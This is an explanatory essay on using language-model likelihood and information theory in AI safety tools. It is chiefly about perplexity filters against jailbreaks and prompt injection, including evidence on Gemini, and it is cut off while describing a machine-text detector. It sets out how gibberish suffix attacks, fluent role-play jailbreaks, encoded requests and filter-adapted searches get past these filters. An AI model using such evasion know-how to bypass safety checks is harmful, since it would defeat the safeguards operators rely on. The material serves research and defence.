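# Language-model likelihood as a measure of information in AI safety tools

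## Probability, surprise and bits

A language model is a program that gives every possible piece of text a probability. Chat assistants use these probabilities to write, repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text. The same probabilities can also measure how well the model predicts text that somebody else has written. The negative base-2 logarithm of a text's probability is a number of bits, which is smaller when the model predicts the text better.

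Safety researchers have built tools that use this number to flag attacks on chatbots, find messages hidden in innocent-looking text, cap how much data can leave a company's servers, score the novelty of a piece of writing, or estimate what a model learned in training. All of them rely on information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to work out how efficiently engineers could transmit messages. Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" (quoted in Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*). Researchers therefore need a further argument to infer harm, secrecy or intent from the number.

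### Tokens and surprisal

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list for one small open model, OLMo 2 1B, has 100,278 entries. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that a token covers 4 to 5 characters on average, depending on the model and the text. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every entry on the list, and these probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying them along the text gives the probability of the whole:

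$$q(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n) = q(x_1)\; q(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots q(x_n \mid x_1 \dots x_{n-1})$$

Here $q$ is the scoring model, the language model whose probabilities are used to measure the text. The product of the token probabilities shrinks fast, and for a page of prose it has hundreds of zeros after the decimal point. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with. The surprisal of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it in context. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit, and a token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits.

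Suppose a scoring model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each given the tokens before it. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, for a total of 9 bits. The probability of the whole text gives the same total, since it is 1/512, or $2^{-9}$. The average, 2.25 bits per token, is the log loss, which many papers call cross-entropy. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the log loss, here $2^{2.25}$, or about 4.76. This means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 4.76 equally likely options.

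*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a log loss of 2.56 nats per token for ordinary English. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and 2.56 nats is about 3.7 bits, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 13. Guessing uniformly at random from OLMo's list of tokens would give a log loss of 16.6 bits per token. At three or four characters per token, 3.7 bits per token is roughly 1 bit per character, which agrees with Shannon's estimate from having people guess the next letter of a text. Different models split text into different tokens, so their per-token figures cannot be compared directly. Scheibner and colleagues therefore converted theirs to bits per character.

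### Why a probability is a code length

The bits are actual binary digits. A code gives each symbol a codeword, which is a string of 0s and 1s. No codeword may be the beginning of another, so that a receiver can read the stream without separators. Grünwald and Vitányi use four symbols with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, so the stream 0111100 splits only into 0, 111, 10 and 0. The codeword lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits equal the surprisals of symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

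This is no accident of the example. By a theorem known as the Kraft inequality, a code of this kind with lengths $l_1, l_2, \dots$ exists if and only if

$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i} \le 1.$$

A codeword of $l_i$ bits uses up $2^{-l_i}$ of a fixed total of 1, so shorter codewords use more of it. If a code uses the whole total, the values $2^{-l_i}$ sum to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. Every such code therefore implies a set of probabilities, and any set of probabilities can be turned into a code by rounding the codeword lengths to whole bits.

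The rounding matters for language. A token with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, and no codeword is shorter than one bit. Arithmetic coding gets round this by encoding the entire text as one number between 0 and 1. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, set out the procedure:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it into slices, one for each possible next token, each as wide as that token's probability.
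2. Keep the slice belonging to the token that actually comes next. Get new probabilities from the model and divide the slice in those proportions.
3. At the end of the text, send just enough binary digits to pin down a stretch lying wholly inside the final slice.

In the four-token example, the slice's width goes from 1 to 1/2, then 1/8, 1/64 and 1/512. The receiver runs the same model, repeats the divisions and sees which slice the number falls in at each step. Narrower slices take more bits to specify. The total number of bits exceeds the summed surprisals by less than two, however long the text is. *Ranking LLMs by compression* (2024) therefore adds up the surprisals to get the compressed length without compressing anything.

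Good prediction produces small files. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, report that as of September 2026 the common program gzip shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the leading entry on a public benchmark, which predicts with neural networks, shrinks it to about 97. Both figures include the size of the program.

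The receiver needs the language model to decode the compressed text, so the model's size has to be counted too. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, but with the model's parameters included, the total was 140 times the size of the original. A tool that only adds up surprisals leaves out the model's size, so its figure is the length of a text for someone who already has that model.

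### One number for the source and the model's errors

Entropy is the average surprisal of a source under its own true probabilities. A source that emits four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits}.$$

The four-token text above averaged 2.25 bits per token because each surprisal counted equally. In a long run from this source, the most probable symbol appears half the time, which lowers the average. Shannon proved that no lossless code can average fewer bits per symbol than the entropy.

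Now let the model be wrong and give each of the four symbols probability 1/4. Every symbol then costs 2 bits, a quarter of a bit more than necessary. The name for this average excess is KL divergence, after Kullback and Leibler. Write $p$ for the source's true probabilities and $q$ for the model's. Adding and subtracting $\log_2 p(x)$ inside the average gives the general rule:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)}_{\text{entropy of the source}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

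The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the source's exactly. Expected log loss is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the source, and a better model gives a tighter bound.

The left-hand side is one measurement, but the right-hand side has two unknowns, so the measurement alone can't determine either of them. When Scheibner and colleagues scored several kinds of English with OLMo 2 1B, poetry took significantly more bits per character than Wikipedia or general web text. They write that it is not clear whether poems really are less predictable or the training data held fewer of them. Bits per character also depended on the amount of context, and on web text they were still falling after about 10,000 characters. Even an excellent model therefore gives the same sentence a different score alone than in its document.

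Low log loss is also ambiguous. Mudumbai and Bell (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, argue that in any long text a model generates, the log loss under that same model settles at the average entropy of its token probabilities. For a toy model that emits the four symbols above, that is 1.75 bits per symbol. But a string consisting only of the first symbol has a log loss of 1 bit per symbol. A model can therefore assign a higher probability to text from another source than to its own typical output. Mudumbai and Bell conclude that the mathematics justifies comparing several models on one text, but not several texts under one model. Detectors that rank texts by perplexity make the second kind of comparison, so the case for them has to rest on experiments.

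### The shortest program

Every figure so far depends on the choice of model. The closest thing to a measure that doesn't is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given text and then stops. Ten thousand 1s in a row have a low complexity, and so do the first ten thousand digits of π, because short programs print them. Most strings have no such program, because there are too few short programs for all of them. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) show in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that fewer than one string in $2^k$ has a program more than $k$ bits shorter than the string itself. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other.

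No program can compute this quantity for every text. If one could, a second program could take a number $m$, go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least $m$. The second program needs a fixed number of bits, plus about $2\log_2 m$ bits to write down $m$. For large $m$ this total is far less than $m$, so a string of complexity at least $m$ would have a description shorter than $m$ bits, which is a contradiction.

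Compressors do bound the complexity from above. A language model, its decoder and the compressed text together make up one program that prints the text, so

$$K(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + c,$$

where $c$ covers the model and decoder and does not depend on the text. For Chinchilla 70B, $c$ is about 140 gigabytes. As a statement about a single prompt the bound is practically empty, and its use is as an ideal that shows which way the errors run. A short code length under a model means the text has regularities that the model captures. A long one may only mean that the model missed the pattern. Far into the expansion of π, a model that has not memorised the digits can do no better than 3.3 bits for each one, indefinitely, though a few lines of code would produce them all.

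### Bits about a question

Code length counts the bits needed to write a text down. A person reading it usually has some question in mind, such as whether a company is about to be sold, and wants to know how far the text helps to answer it. These are different quantities, and a record of coin flips pulls them apart completely. It is as expensive to store as a string can be, and it says nothing about the company. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the more familiar example of a configuration file full of random access keys and hashes, which is costly to encode and offers a model almost nothing to learn. (Random bits do matter when the question is about the bits themselves, as with a password.)

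Shannon's measure for the second quantity is mutual information, which is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that remains once the text is known. It assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) object to this assumption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, using the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. A reader with unlimited computing power could break the cipher, so by Shannon's measure the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, even if nobody can read them.

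Their remedy is to name the readers. Let $\mathcal V$ be a class of predictors, for instance all the models one could get by fine-tuning a particular network. Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ the answer to the question and $\varnothing$ an empty input. For a predictor $f$, write $f[X](Y)$ for the probability it gives the true answer after reading the text. Usable information, or V-information, is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big] \;-\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

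The usable information in a text, for a given class of readers, is the lowest log loss any reader in the class can reach without the text, minus the lowest any can reach with it. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, the lowest log loss without the text is 1 bit. If the best reader, given the text, always puts 80% on one answer and is right 80% of the time, the log loss falls to 0.72 bits, so the text holds 0.28 bits of usable information for that class. A reader who was always certain and always right would extract the full bit.

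If the class contains every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information. The result is zero when the text and answer are unrelated, and it is never negative as long as the readers can ignore the text.

Computation can increase usable information, whereas under the data processing inequality, no processing of a text can increase its mutual information with anything else. Once the intercepted messages are decrypted, readers who could do nothing with them before can predict the plans. Decryption adds no facts, but it does work that the readers in $\mathcal V$ cannot do themselves. Shannon's measure is defined as if they could. Usable information is asymmetric for the same reason. If a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, the input may provide a lot of usable information about the output, while the output provides almost none about the input.

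*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates the quantity by fine-tuning a model twice, once on texts paired with answers and once on answers paired with an empty input, and comparing the two log losses on fresh examples. The quantity is defined using the best predictor in the class, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that training a large language model is not guaranteed to find that predictor. A low estimate can therefore mean either that training went badly or that the text contains little usable information about the answer. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) keeps the same idea but replaces log loss with whatever score suits the task.

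### Four forms of the measurement

Safety tools use likelihood in four forms. The simplest is the surprisal of one text under one scoring model, in total or per token. Computing it requires only the model and the text, but the result combines the unpredictability of the source with the model's errors.

A ratio between two models removes part of that mixture. Subtract the surprisal under a reference model $r$ from the surprisal under the scoring model $q$. On average over a source $p$, the entropy of the source cancels:

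$$\big(H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big) - \big(H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)\big) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)$$

Text that is hard to predict gets a low probability from both models, and this shared difficulty cancels when they are compared. The comparison measures how much worse one model fits the text than the other, so the choice of reference model is decisive.

Other tools measure how much the log-probability of a fixed answer $y$ rises when something is added to the context before it. Ethayarajh and colleagues compute this difference between their two fine-tuned models for single cases and call it pointwise V-information. Unlike the average, it can be negative. In a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable English or not, "It is a golden hair" is labelled "acceptable" and scores −3.25 bits, which means the label was about a tenth as probable with the sentence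 as without it. Some of the lowest-scoring items had the wrong label.

The last form adds up surprisals while a model learns, scoring each item before training on it, as a prequential code does. The change in surprisal during training matters most here. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the output of three cellular automata, simple rules that update a row of black and white cells. On rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the loss dropped quickly and then went flat. On rule 30, whose output looks random to any reader with limited computing power, the loss never improved. On rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, it kept falling throughout training. Rule 30's output took the most bits to encode, but the model learned nothing from it and learned the most from rule 54.

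## Perplexity filters for prompts

A perplexity filter computes the average surprisal of a prompt under one scoring model and flags the prompt if the average is too high. Researchers proposed it in 2023 as a defence against automatically generated jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse, and until then people had mostly written them by hand. That year Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that searches for a string of tokens to add to the end of a harmful request so that the model complies. Strings found on freely available models often also worked on commercial ones such as ChatGPT.

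### Why the attack strings looked like gibberish

The strings mixed fragments of words, stray punctuation and scraps of code. The search kept tokens that made the model more likely to comply, whether or not the result was readable. Readable strings are so rare that such a search almost never ends on one. OLMo's vocabulary of 100,278 tokens allows about $2^{332}$ different strings of twenty tokens. If ordinary English carries 3.7 bits per token, very roughly $2^{74}$ of those strings are ordinary English.

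A scoring model trained on ordinary text gives most of the tokens in such a string a very low probability. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) produced 1,407 prompts with the program and scored them using GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, which is about 10 bits per token, and every prompt they counted as a real attack was above 200. A leftover group scored below 18 because the program had not yet replaced its starting text, a row of twenty exclamation marks, which is easy to predict because it is repetitive, even though it isn't natural prose.

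### From token scores to a decision

The filter works in three steps:

1. Run the prompt through the scoring model and record the surprisal of each token. The scoring model can be the chat model itself, which computes these probabilities anyway, or a smaller separate one.
2. Average the surprisals. A whole-prompt filter takes one average over all the tokens. A windowed filter takes an average over each short run of tokens and keeps the highest.
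3. Compare the result with a threshold, and flag the prompt if it is higher.

Measuring perplexity over short windows keeps ordinary text elsewhere in a prompt from diluting the score of an attack string. Suppose an attack string of 20 tokens averages 13 bits per token and follows a 20-token request that averages 5 bits. The whole prompt averages 9 bits, a perplexity of 512, which is far above the 32 of the request alone. If the same string instead follows 380 tokens of ordinary text that also averages 5 bits, the average falls to 5.4 bits and the perplexity to 42, close to that of the ordinary text. A window of 10 tokens inside the string still averages 13 bits, a perplexity of 8,192. The drawback is that a long prompt contains many windows, and one odd stretch is enough to flag the whole prompt.

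*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both versions on five open chat models of about 7 billion parameters, using each model to score its own prompts. Both thresholds came from AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The whole-prompt threshold was the highest perplexity of any request, and the windowed threshold was the highest perplexity of any 10-token window. By design, every AdvBench request therefore passed the filter, which was meant to catch only the string added to a request, leaving the request itself to the model's training.

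At these settings, the windowed filter caught every optimised prompt on all five models. The whole-prompt filter caught every one on four models and missed 1% on the fifth. Both filters also flagged some harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. The whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of these on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the scoring model.

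Jain and colleagues considered this rate too high for a filter that drops every prompt it flags, and a simple calculation supports their view. If one prompt in a thousand carries an attack, a filter that catches every attack but also flags 8.9% of harmless prompts will flag about 89 of them for each attack.

### Adding the length of the prompt

To find the source of the false alarms, Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 harmless prompts. Some had perplexities ten times higher than those of attack strings. Many of these were single words or brief phrases, often containing non-English words, mathematics, program code or spelling mistakes. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so the opening of a text, which the scoring model has to predict with almost no context, raises the perplexity of a short text more than that of a long one. The attack prompts were long because each held a complete request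 followed by a string.

A small classifier trained on perplexity and length in tokens had an F2 score of 94.2% on test data, against 87.2% for the best single perplexity threshold, which was close to 1,000. The F2 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and gives more weight to the first. The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks. The scores imply at most a few false alarms among some 26,000 harmless test prompts, but those prompts came from public datasets and may not resemble what users type into a chat service.

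The test data also included 23 human-written jailbreaks, and the classifier missed all of them. They were fluent and had perplexities similar to those of ordinary prompts.

### The filter on Gemini

A filter can also check text that a model fetches while working. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data such as an email, and a model that reads the email for its user may follow them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested defences against this. In the tests, the hidden instructions told Gemini to send the attacker private information from the user's conversation, such as a passport number.

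The team ran three automated attacks. Beam Search adds random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write instructions in natural language. The perplexity filter scored only the retrieved text, with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless emails.

| Attack | Detected on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Detected on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best success rate on Gemini 2.0, no defence | Best success rate on Gemini 2.0, with filter |
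|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 75% | 68.75% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Actor Critic | 0% | 0% | 96.8% | 65.4% |
| TAP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |

On Gemini 1.5, the filter detected most of the gibberish prompts but none of the natural-language ones. The team had expected this, since readable text produces no spike in perplexity.

The result for Beam Search on Gemini 2.0 seems at odds with the detection rates. Part of the difference may come from the models, as the team found that defences often performed differently on the two versions. The measures also differ, because a detection rate counts all the strings an attack produced, while the success rate is for the best single string. The filter scores only the retrieved text, so a string that passes once will pass for any user. An attacker who loses three-quarters of a batch of strings to the filter can send the rest.

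The team also repeated the attacks with the filter running during the search for strings. Actor Critic's success rate rose to 75%, but Beam Search's fell to 68% and TAP's to 62.4%. Shi and colleagues suspect that when success falls, the defence is giving the search a poor signal to follow and leaving the model as vulnerable as before. An attacker could still use the strings found without the filter, which succeeded more often.

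A window of 20 tokens gave the best balance of detections and false alarms, twice the length that Jain and colleagues had chosen. The team warns that one window and one threshold may not suit every topic. Code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and a filter tuned on ordinary emails may flag them. (A threshold can also stop fitting when the scoring model or the traffic changes.)

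For comparison, the team asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether its input contained an injection. It detected all of the Actor Critic and Beam Search strings and 98.7% of the TAP strings, and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless emails. A check that took account of meaning could therefore recognise the natural-language strings. But on Gemini 2.0, attacks adapted to this check succeeded up to 66% of the time.

### Harmful text that reads fluently

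The handwritten jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas missed were a small sample from 2023. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested the same weakness with a larger sample of 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them collected from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit communities and code repositories. The prompts use role-play, invented characters and hypothetical situations, all in fluent language. The researchers tried them on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters.

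The perplexity filter used a sliding window of 10 tokens and five thresholds, giving 3,000 records in all. It flagged none of them, including the 346 successful attacks.

The 346 successes include repeats, because each prompt appears once per threshold for every model. They amount to about 69 per 600 conversations. Nearly all were on Granite 4.1 and Phi-4. The other four models had refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so the model's training mattered far more than the filter.

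Pratap and colleagues conclude that no threshold would have worked, because the attacks scored at or below the range of harmless text. Bad configuration could also explain why a detector never fires, and the audit did not measure how often the filter would flag harmless prompts. Their conclusion needs support from experiments that score both attacks and harmless text.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies documents that an attacker plants in the collection a question-answering system searches. It reports how well perplexity detects them as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means that a threshold can separate the two perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.760 on one set of general questions and 0.548 on another. On financial texts it was 0.197, which means the planted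 documents were usually easier to predict than the clean ones. Their mean perplexity was 11.4, against 20.1 for the clean texts. A filter could flag low perplexity instead, but it would then flag the most readable legitimate documents.

A perplexity filter flags texts that score above a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. If attacks and harmless texts have the same distribution of scores, the two rates are equal at every threshold, so a filter that catches half of the attacks also flags half of the harmless texts. Moving the threshold then reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

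Perplexity measures how closely a text's words and their order match the text on which the scoring model was trained. Harmful intent can be expressed in any wording. A pharmacist and a poisoner might ask about a lethal dose in exactly the same words, and no score computed from the prompt alone could then tell them apart. More often the harm is evident from what the prompt asks for, even though its sentences are ordinary, as when a story asks a fictional chemist to explain a synthesis. Perplexity filters worked in 2023 because one popular attack happened to produce strangely worded text.

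### What it costs an attacker to be fluent

Attackers can also optimize their strings for low perplexity. Jain and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew everything about the filter, but their search could not find strings that were both predictable and effective. With enough weight on low perplexity, the strings almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, though only 20% passed the windowed one. However, harmful requests with these strings added succeeded only about as often as requests with nothing added.

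Jain and colleagues concluded from this that a filter that increased the computation needed for an attack could be worthwhile even if some attacks got past it, because attacks on text already took 100,000 to a million times more computation than attacks on image classifiers. They limited this conclusion to the search methods then available.

Later attacks are harder to catch with a perplexity filter. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) collects 1,012 attack prompts from five families of automated attack. Three of these families were designed to keep the text fluent, and the perplexities of their prompts overlap with those of harmless prompts. Fluent attacks are also no longer necessarily expensive. Shi and colleagues put the cost of making a highly successful attack string against an undefended Gemini 2.0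 Flash at less than $10, and the natural-language attack TAP generally needed the fewest queries.

### Counting word pairs in place of a neural model

One reply to adaptive attackers is to fix a standard of fluency and ask which attacks can meet it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) does this with a table of counts in place of a neural scoring model. An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens, and the paper uses runs of two. Its counts come from a trillion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. In its basic form, the probability of token $b$ after token $a$ is

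$$q(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{number of times } a \text{ is followed by } b}{\text{number of times } a \text{ appears}}.$$

The filter averages the surprisals over windows of 8 tokens, with a threshold that lets 99.9% of real text through. An attack qualifies only if it gets past this filter. The "threat model" in the title is this limit on what an attacker is allowed to do. The token-pair counts do not depend on the model under attack, so researchers can hold attacks on different models to the same standard. When the filter rejects a prompt, an analyst can also look up which pairs of tokens were rare.

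The filter stopped gibberish strings that weren't designed to evade it. Attacks adapted to the filter still worked, but less often. On Llama 2 7B, an open Meta model, the success rate fell from 90% to 62%. The paper argues that Jain and colleagues had tested their filter against weak adaptive attacks, which gave a false sense of security. That criticism seems fair, given the 62% success rate against a filter that passes nearly all real text.

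Neural perplexity filters did not lower the attack success rate any further than the table of pairs did, although they need more computation. The table uses only one previous token, while a neural model can use the whole prompt. Since the better predictor stopped no more attacks, an even better one is unlikely to fix the filter.

A filter that uses this table of word-pair counts rejects a large share of text in Finnish, Hungarian and several other languages, because their word pairs are rare in the table. It would therefore treat many ordinary questions in Finnish as likely attacks.

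### Counting characters per token

Some attackers hide a harmful request in a cipher or an encoding, hoping that the chat model will decode it but the safety checks will not. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a filter that detects such text from the average number of characters per token in the prompt, without computing any probabilities.

The average number of characters per token can reveal enciphered text because of how developers build token lists. The usual procedure, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. Common words end up as single tokens. Enciphered words are rare, so the tokenizer splits them into short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan give the example of a 613-character English passage, which OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer splits into 128 tokens, an average of 4.8 characters each.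 After a cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, an average of 2.1 characters each.

Token count is a crude measure of code length. GPT-4o's token list has about 200,000 entries, so a code that gives every token the same number of bits needs 17.6 bits per token. Compared with storing each character separately in 8 bits, this code compresses the English passage to 3.7 bits per character and slightly expands the enciphered one to 8.4.

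The researchers took about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways, including reversed text and binary digits. The best thresholds for separating encoded prompts from normal ones lay between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token for the four tokenizers they tried, and accuracy was above 99% for every encoding. The method needed only about three tokens of text, so a sliding window can find an encoded phrase inside an otherwise normal prompt. When they scored the same prompts for perplexity with three small models, the scores of normal and encoded prompts overlapped.

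Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, which caused problems for the filter. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore run a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which often needs several tokens for a single Chinese character. Decoding those tokens one at a time produces more characters than the original text had. This shows that the prompt is not written in Latin letters and digits, so the filter can treat it separately.

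The harmless prompts in the main test were all in English, so the 99% is weak evidence of how the filter would handle traffic full of access keys or encoded files, which people send for legitimate reasons. The filter also doesn't help against fluent attacks, because a role-play jailbreak in plain English breaks into the same long tokens as any other English.

### Looking for a change within the prompt

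If attackers can match the perplexity of normal text, another property of the model's probabilities may still reveal an attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues look at entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are before it reads that token. They suggest that high-entropy points, where many tokens are plausible, suit an attacker, who can choose among those tokens without making the text less fluent.

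Their detector uses the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before every conversation, as a sample of normal text. From it they compute a typical entropy (the median) and a typical deviation from it. For the $t$-th token of the user's message, let $Z_t$ be the number of typical deviations by which the entropy exceeds the typical value. The detector keeps a running total,

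$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t),$$

which starts at zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. In normal text the values above and below the baseline roughly cancel, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the entropy stays high for many tokens in a row, the total climbs. An isolated spike usually fades before it reaches the threshold. The last point at which the total was zero gives an estimate of where the attack string begins.

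To test the entropy detector, Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks. This matching made whole-prompt perplexity nearly useless, with an AUC within 0.04 of 0.5 on all six models. On Llama 2 7B, the entropy detector reached an AUC of 0.88, against 0.46 for perplexity. The test measures what entropy adds when perplexity can't separate attacks from harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how well perplexity would work on natural traffic.

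The gain over a windowed filter was smaller. On the F1 score, which weighs missed attacks and false alarms equally, the entropy detector scored 0.82 and the best windowed filter 0.74. Flagging every prompt would have scored 0.67 on this test, so the windowed filter was still slightly useful. The entropy detector also located attacks more accurately, with 79.6% of its alarms falling inside the attack string, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity.

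All 1,012 attacks consisted of a request followed by an added string, so each had a point where the text changed. A role-play jailbreak that one person wrote from start to finish may not have such a point.

### A cheap first check

Perplexity filters are still useful against the gibberish attack strings that inspired them. These strings are easy to generate with public code, and a filter catches most of them with very little extra computation when the chat model is also the scoring model. An operator can run the same calculation on text leaving a server. The filter also forces attackers to find a method that produces readable text, though this is a smaller obstacle now than it was in 2023.

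Jain and colleagues suggest passing a flagged prompt to other defences rather than discarding it, or using repeated flags as one sign of a malicious user. One such defence is to have another model paraphrase the prompt, which tends to destroy a gibberish string but leaves a harmless question mostly intact. If the filter flags a harmless question by mistake, the model can then answer a slightly reworded version instead of refusing.

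Other tools have to judge the content. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested leading jailbreaks against filters that classify text as harmful or harmless. The filters caught many attacks that had beaten a chat model on its own, with little added delay or cost. The remaining problem was false alarms, often set off by words such as "bomb" in a historical or medical discussion. A perplexity filter would let those prompts through, just as a content filter need not flag a page of mathematics.

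Running a content filter on every prompt takes computing power, and screening prompts first with an easily computed score can reduce the amount. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with their entropy detector and LLaMA Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify prompts and responses. They sent only prompts with high enough entropy scores to LLaMA Guard and treated the rest as harmless. On mostly harmless traffic, this cut calls to LLaMA Guard by 17% to 22% while detecting attacks about as well as before.

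Exempting normal-looking prompts from the content filter is risky because a fluent jailbreak can then bypass the one tool that might have recognised it. Jain and colleagues' arrangement avoids this risk by adding checks for strange prompts without removing any from ordinary ones.

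## Comparing two models' likelihoods

A perplexity filter flags any text its scoring model predicts badly, including mathematics, program code and Finnish. Comparing the scoring model with a reference model cancels much of the effect of a text being hard to predict. For a text $x$, the surprisal under the reference model $r$ minus the surprisal under the scoring model $q$ is $\log_2\frac{q(x)}{r(x)}$, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

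Suppose a paragraph about enzymes takes 400 bits to encode under a general model and 340 bits under a copy of that model with extra training on biology papers. The 60-bit difference reflects what the copy learned from the extra training, because the names, figures and phrasing that neither model could predict add the same number of bits to both totals. The difference also leaves out any patterns that both models miss. If neither model recognizes a row of digits as part of π, the digits take the same number of bits under both, and the comparison doesn't reveal where they come from.

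Detectors of machine-written text compare two models' likelihoods for a text to check whether a machine wrote it. Auditors also use such comparisons to learn about a model, and they can do this with almost any text.

### Low perplexity as a sign of machine writing

The simplest detector of machine-written text flags text with a perplexity below some threshold, whereas a perplexity filter flags text above one. It relies on the fact that language models usually predict a chat model's writing better than a person's. Platforms want such tools to catch bots and fake product reviews, and schools want them to catch cheating.

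Results depend heavily on the scoring model, and a model that predicts text better is not necessarily better at detecting machine-generated text. Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) report in *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that a model with 125 million parameters detected GPT-4's writing with an AUC of 0.90, while one with 6 billion reached only 0.65.

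Detection is also difficult because the detector doesn't have the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer was unsurprising given that request, but a capybara astrophysicist is very surprising without it, and the scoring model gave the passage a higher perplexity than the average for either human or machine text. A detector that relied on a perplexity threshold would have classified the passage as human-written.

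*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had already stopped relying on the raw level of probability. Its method compares a text's log probability with that of slightly reworded versions. Text sampled from a model tends to sit near a local peak of the model's log probability, so small changes usually lower it, while changes to human writing do so less consistently. This method also misclassified the capybara passage as human-written, though only narrowly.

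### The Binoculars score

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, divides the surprisal of a text by an estimate of how surprising a machine's continuation would have been in the same places. The scoring model $q$ is Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and the reference model $r$ is Falcon-7B, the model from which its developers made it. Write $x_{<i}$ for the tokens before the $i$-th one, and let $v$ run over every token on the models' shared list. For a text of $n$ tokens the score is

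$$B(x)=\frac{-\frac1n\sum_{i}\log q(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{-\frac1n\sum_{i}\sum_{v} r(v\mid x_{<i})\,\log q(v\mid x_{<i})}.$$

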